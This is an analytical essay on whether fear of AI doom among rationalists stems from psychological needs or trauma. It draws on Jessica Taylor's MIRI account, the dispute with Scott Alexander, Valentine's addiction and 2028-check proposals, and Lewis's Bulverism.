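Yuan's account could support three different claims: that believing in AI doom harms people, that people keep believing in it because of their needs regardless of the evidence, and that the belief is false. These claims are easy to confuse because someone who hears that a belief ruined lives and made people feel important will probably start to doubt it.

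He clearly claims that believing in AI doom is harmful. He describes what the belief did to his own life and says more generally that it distorts the ability to care about anything else. His own case is good evidence that this can happen, but it doesn't show how often. The reply that called the dynamics real but not universal suggests that some members live with the same belief without much trouble. The harm is also little evidence about whether the belief is true, since someone correctly diagnosed with a fatal illness may also drop their studies and lose interest in their friends.

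Yuan only comes close to making the claim about needs. He says that the belief made people feel cosmically significant, and that most ambition in the community came from something other than compassion. These remarks are about what people got out of the belief or why they worked so hard, and he doesn't say that they would have stopped believing in AI doom if it had made them feel ordinary. To show that, he would need to find people whose needs had changed while the arguments they heard stayed the same, and see whether their beliefs changed too. Yuan himself is a possible example, since he worked on his emotions for years and lost confidence in timelines. But during those years he also heard new arguments and fell out with the community, so it's unclear which of these made him lose confidence.

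Yuan doesn't claim in any of these remarks that AI doom is false. He comes closest when he comments that estimates of when dangerous AI will arrive are mostly noise. This undermines his old way of making decisions, because such an estimate is a poor reason to give up a pension. It is an equally poor reason to relax, because if nobody can estimate the date, he has no grounds for thinking that disaster is 20 years away or that it is further off.

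## The dispute over psychological explanations of AI fear, 2021 to 2026

The direct replies to Yuan have been brief or private. Benquo suspected in 2018 that Yuan's timelines came from the people around him, and Yuan reported in a comment under *The Relationship Between the Village and the Mission* that people who read his unpublished document about Berkeley had mostly responded well. The longer argument has been about similar claims by Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, and Valentine, one of CFAR's founders. Taylor blames her surroundings for her distress, while Valentine suspects that the distress came first and AI gave people something to attach it to.

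### Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI

Taylor finished a master's degree at Stanford and turned down a job at Google to work at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. She took a pay cut because she thought AI alignment, the problem of making AI act as people intend, mattered more. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she responded to Zoe Curzi's account of Leverage Research, another Bay Area group that mixed intense self-improvement with a plan to save the world. Taylor thought it was plainly false that, as someone had written, established rationalist communities had norms that prevented the kind of thing Curzi described.

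Taylor's story centers on timelines, or predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. At a conference in early 2017, another attendee joked about a "short timelines bug" going around. A prominent researcher was apparently persuading people that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 15 years, and leaders at MIRI and CFAR came to agree. MIRI then became much more secretive and told its researchers not to ask one another what they were working on. When Taylor doubted that human-level AI was close, someone in the community told her she must think she was better at "meta-rationality" than Yudkowsky. People also discouraged her from publishing her own estimate, arguing that open discussion of timelines among rationalists would make AI come sooner.

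There may be good reasons to keep a dangerous AI design secret. But keeping the forecast out of public discussion is different, because the forecast was part of the reason for the secrecy and outsiders could have helped check it.

Taylor says she kept noticing ways other people weren't up to solving the alignment problem, until solving it seemed to be her job alone. She and others drifted away from family and old friends who didn't understand why the work was so important. Yuan later told Bloomberg much the same about his friends and about feeling "cosmically significant".

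In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic break, which involved psychedelic drugs, and spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She believed she had destroyed significant parts of the world. She suggested it was unsurprising that she came to think she could destroy the world with her mind, since people had encouraged her for over a year to consider that a blog post about AI forecasting might help destroy it. She also counted at least three other psychiatric hospitalisations in the immediate social circle of MIRI and CFAR.

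She didn't conclude that the danger from AI was imaginary, or even that she should have gone to Google. She also defended people who think their work is unusually important. She argued that anyone who manages to do something very hard is special in that respect, so feeling special isn't a good reason not to try.

### The argument about Michael Vassar

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in the comments that Taylor's post left out important context. He connected most of the cases to people around Michael Vassar, who had once run MIRI and later became a critic of it. According to Alexander, this circle taught that ordinary society was corrupt and traumatizing, encouraged people to take psychedelics, and discouraged them from getting psychiatric treatment. He said he didn't have hard evidence for all of this.

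Alexander added an update after talking to Vassar, who disagreed with him. They agreed that one part of the community had a cluster of related psychoses around 2017, but Vassar might not have been a central member of it. Alexander still suspected that other people had spread ideas Vassar had unwittingly come up with, which Vassar denied.

Many readers found the comment more convincing than the post. In *Occupational Infohazards*, her December 2021 follow-up, Taylor reported that her first post had fallen from over 200 points to 61, while Alexander's comment stood at 382. She answered him point by point, writing that she had taken psychedelics before she talked much with Vassar, that she already thought people around her were acting harmfully, and that discussing it with him was a relief. She also wrote that when she became ill, friends looked after her at home for about a week and then, in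 communication with Vassar, sent her to a hospital. If her account is right, Alexander's claim about discouraging treatment doesn't fit her case.

She also wrote that at least two former MIRI employees who had not talked much with Vassar had experienced psychosis. Two other people, who had been ill during periods when they talked with him a lot, said that he wasn't the main cause, and one of them said he had encouraged her to take fewer drugs.

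Taylor put more weight on her job. MIRI expected her to think about AI strategy, which people there thought included scenarios in which an AI tortures astronomical numbers of people. While psychotic, she imagined herself creating hell, which she called "a natural extension of this line of thought".

Taylor and Alexander could both be partly right. Drugs and lost sleep might help explain why someone became psychotic when she did, and her work might explain why her delusions were about destroying the world. Delusions can reflect a person's work even if the work didn't cause the psychosis, just as a monk who becomes psychotic for other reasons might see devils.

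Taylor later made a rough comparison with the general population. About 3 per cent of people have a psychotic break in their lifetime, so MIRI would need to have had 100 employees for three cases to match that rate. She acknowledged that the numbers were noisy. The three cases also occurred within a few years rather than over whole lifetimes, which makes them look more unusual than the comparison suggests. But MIRI may have attracted people who were already at higher risk, as one reader suggested. A similar selection effect complicates the case against Vassar. Taylor said she listened to him partly because he was pointing out things she had noticed at MIRI, so people already in trouble there may have been more likely to seek him out.

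The crises themselves are hard to dismiss. In *Adele Lopez's Shortform*, someone connected with CFAR recalls trying to track mental health emergencies in the broader community and spending more than 200 hours on psychosis. This person felt a duty mainly to AI risk and to recruiting people to work on it.

Yuan's complaint was about something milder than psychosis and probably much more common. Anna Salamon, who had invited him to his first workshop, wrote that over 12 years she had talked with "small hundreds" of people who were coming to take such scenarios seriously. She guessed that this is often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. People stopped believing they were allowed rest or free time, and some agonised over whether they could ever again justify buying a hot cocoa. She wasn't running a survey, but she had seen many more people than Yuan could describe from his own life.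 She was also recruiting for the cause, so she had no obvious reason to exaggerate the damage.

### Fear as an addiction

Valentine helped found CFAR in 2012 and left in 2018. Two years later he concluded that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug". In a 2022 LessWrong post, he told readers caught in the same "game" how to get out.

Valentine compared the addiction to alcoholism. Someone drinks to numb a feeling they can't bear, such as inadequacy, but drinking doesn't address the cause, so the feeling returns and they drink again. He thought frightening ideas about AI could work the same way, by setting off the body's fight-or-flight response, which masks the older pain without resolving it. He used "sobriety" to mean giving up the distraction and facing the underlying pain until the temptation faded.

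The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo agreed that fear often leads to bad decisions and that many rationalists were running on a kind of emergency power. But he disliked the choice between staying in the game and leaving it. He thought almost all the good and important work in history had been done by people still partway through dealing with their emotions. Valentine answered that he wasn't asking anyone to heal completely first, but he did think there was "basically no point" in working on AI risk until a person had dissolved this particular pattern, or could at least notice it starting and keep it from taking control.

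That is still far too strong. A terrified engineer can find a crack in a bridge, and a calm colleague can check it. Other people can check much AI research in the same way, by rerunning an experiment or working through a proof. Valentine's warning is more useful for decisions that rest on one person's judgement, such as whether an emergency justifies deceiving the public.

A regular called gjm wrote that the post would have been very valuable had it said that *some* people's terror about AI comes from pain that has nothing to do with AI. gjm complained that it instead told anyone stressed about AI that they were hallucinating. Another reader said their inner experience wasn't like this, "not even a little", and that they still expected AI to wipe out humanity. Someone else recognised their former self in the description and thought the advice would have helped them a lot, but still considered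 AI a decent candidate for killing everyone.

These last two replies count against the view that fear sustains the belief. One person had the belief without the fear, and the other seems to have kept the belief after the fear had eased. The replies don't refute gjm's version, which is only about some people. One commenter suggested finding out how many people it fits by listing a dozen signs of being in the game and letting readers report which ones applied to them.

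In another exchange, a commenter thought it should "raise some eyebrows" that the people most scared of advanced AI are also the most scared of not developing it. Someone replied by questioning whether this was true, and pointed out that even if it was, it need not be a sign of a psychological problem, because both fears depend on how powerful you expect AI to be. During the Second World War, the people who thought nuclear weapons would decide the war may well have been the same ones who thought they would be catastrophic.

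### The infant and the 2028 check

Valentine's explanation in *Consider chilling out in 2028* goes further back, to infancy. He suggests that if many very bright people were hurt before they had words or even a concept of other people, for example by a mother who wouldn't hold them, the pain could colour how they see the whole world.

As adults they still want someone to hold them, but they can "cry" only by describing the world as horrifying. When they meet others like themselves, everyone agrees about how terrible things are. This feels a little like being heard, but nobody has been comforted, so they have to cry louder, and the group's picture of the future gets steadily worse. A friend of Valentine's compared this to a Shepard tone, a sound that loops but seems to rise forever.

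Valentine gives an example from his own life, though it isn't about infancy. At a Circling retreat, probably in 2015, he was explaining that humanity was ignoring its real problems. The facilitator didn't follow all of it, but told him he seemed upset and offered him a hug. Valentine started crying. He still thought his ideas had been sensible, but underneath them he was "just upset", and nobody had addressed that before.

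His crying at the hug shows that he was distressed, but not why. Someone who had correctly concluded that humanity was in danger might also cry when a kind stranger hugged them. Valentine says he isn't sure the trauma explanation applies to LessWrong at all, and that its details don't matter much to him. His father thought instead that people who can't face their own deaths treat ordinary problems as the end of the world. When his parents were young, the warnings were about unbreathable air and a population collapse.

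Valentine also admits that the story might be hard to disprove if it is false. When someone says their fear is a response to evidence, he can answer that the hurt infant is pushing the question away. If both "yes, I'm traumatized" and "no, I'm not" support the theory, asking people can't test it. A critic of his earlier post had made a similar complaint, that you could use the same reasoning to tell a Red Sox fan he was addicted to suffering and treat any disagreement as more proof.

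Valentine tried to find a check that didn't depend on what people say about themselves. He was writing in mid-2025, soon after the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. He proposed that if the situation in January 2028 felt basically the same as when he wrote, and people still said that disaster was imminent, the community should stop and seriously reconsider its focus on doom. He compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share automatically once it falls to a set price. He didn't want to call off current efforts, and had preordered Yudkowsky's new book about the danger.

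Several readers thought the date was much too early. One said that most people they knew with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 most likely, so an uneventful 2028 wouldn't contradict them. Another pointed out that if little had changed by then, that would be evidence for longer timelines but little evidence of how dangerous superintelligence will be when it comes. This reader compared waiting to see whether it kills anyone to pulling the trigger to find out if a gun is loaded.

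Valentine replied that he was instead asking what people should expect to see if distress were driving the talk of doom. One answer was that predictions would keep turning out too pessimistic, but he agreed this was a slow and noisy test. He also worried that waiting a decade to check would be just what someone avoiding the question would do.

The thread contains some evidence against the comparison to a Shepard tone, which only ever seems to rise, because two commenters became less alarmed when they thought the facts called for it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, said that his timelines had lengthened by about a year over the previous year, and that this had been "really nice, psychologically". The other commenter had written in the mid-2000s that they expected superintelligence around 2035 to 2045, had backed away from that by about 2018 because progress was too slow, and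 returned to it after seeing what GPT-3.5 could do.

Taylor, by contrast, remembered someone around MIRI and CFAR who noticed that their AI timelines kept getting shorter and decided to shorten them in one step. This can be sensible, because someone who can predict which way they will change their mind should change it now. But it only works if the earlier changes came from evidence. If they came from friends getting more worried, the person has only become more worried sooner, without any new evidence.

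The 20-year horizon that Yuan remembered from about 2013 would end around 2033. In the 2025 discussion of Valentine's post, Kokotajlo gave even odds that artificial general intelligence would arrive by the end of 2028, and another commenter's median estimate for AI that transforms the world was 2030 to 2032.

Compared with those forecasts, expecting very powerful AI within 20 years of 2013 doesn't look extravagant. Whether such AI would end humanity is a separate question. The forecasts also can't settle Valentine's question, because they come from the people whose fear is in dispute. He expected things to look ever more dire in 2028 in any case, so distinguishing a real change from a change of mood would require measurements of AI progress that don't depend on how frightened anyone is.

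### What a motive can tell you

C. S. Lewis used the word Bulverism for explaining how an opponent came to be so silly without first showing that he is wrong. He named it after an invented character, Ezekiel Bulver, who learns the method as a boy when his father argues that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third and his mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man." The theorem is true even if the father argues for it because he enjoys correcting his wife.

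Suppose two people have the same dread of AI, and Valentine is right that each was a frightened child who has been looking for something to be frightened of ever since. The first has spent years studying how AI systems learn, and has a sound argument that current training methods will produce systems nobody can control. The second can only say that everyone in his group house is terrified. If therapy cured them both, the first person's argument would be exactly as good as before. The explanation about their childhoods is equally true of both, so it doesn't help in deciding which of them to believe.

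Most people can't check the first person's argument, however, so they have to decide how much to trust her, and it is fair to ask about motives when they do. Yuan described a similar situation in 2013, when he warned that people who can't judge arguments are at the mercy of whichever ones they happen to encounter.

Suppose a listener starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance of disaster. A careful expert would raise the alarm nine times out of ten if disaster were coming, and one time in ten if it weren't, so her alarm should raise the listener's estimate to 50 per cent. But if the expert is so anxious that she would raise the alarm eight times out of ten even when nothing was wrong, it should raise the estimate only to about 11 per cent.

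Learning that someone is driven by fear can be a good reason to ignore their alarm, but it doesn't make the danger less likely than the listener thought before hearing them. People who say "they're just traumatized, so AI is fine" have lowered their estimate below 10 per cent without evidence. Anyone who can read the argument for themselves should do so rather than worry about who wrote it.

The same questions apply to people who feel calm. Someone who has just bought a house or works for an AI company has reasons to hope that nothing terrible will happen. One commenter on Valentine's 2022 post worried that "sobriety" could turn into the ordinary bias towards majority opinion. Another, who wasn't panicking about AI, wondered whether this meant they were lying to themselves about believing in the danger. They pictured the disaster to see whether it would bring up terror or expose self-deception,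 and mostly felt a quiet sadness.
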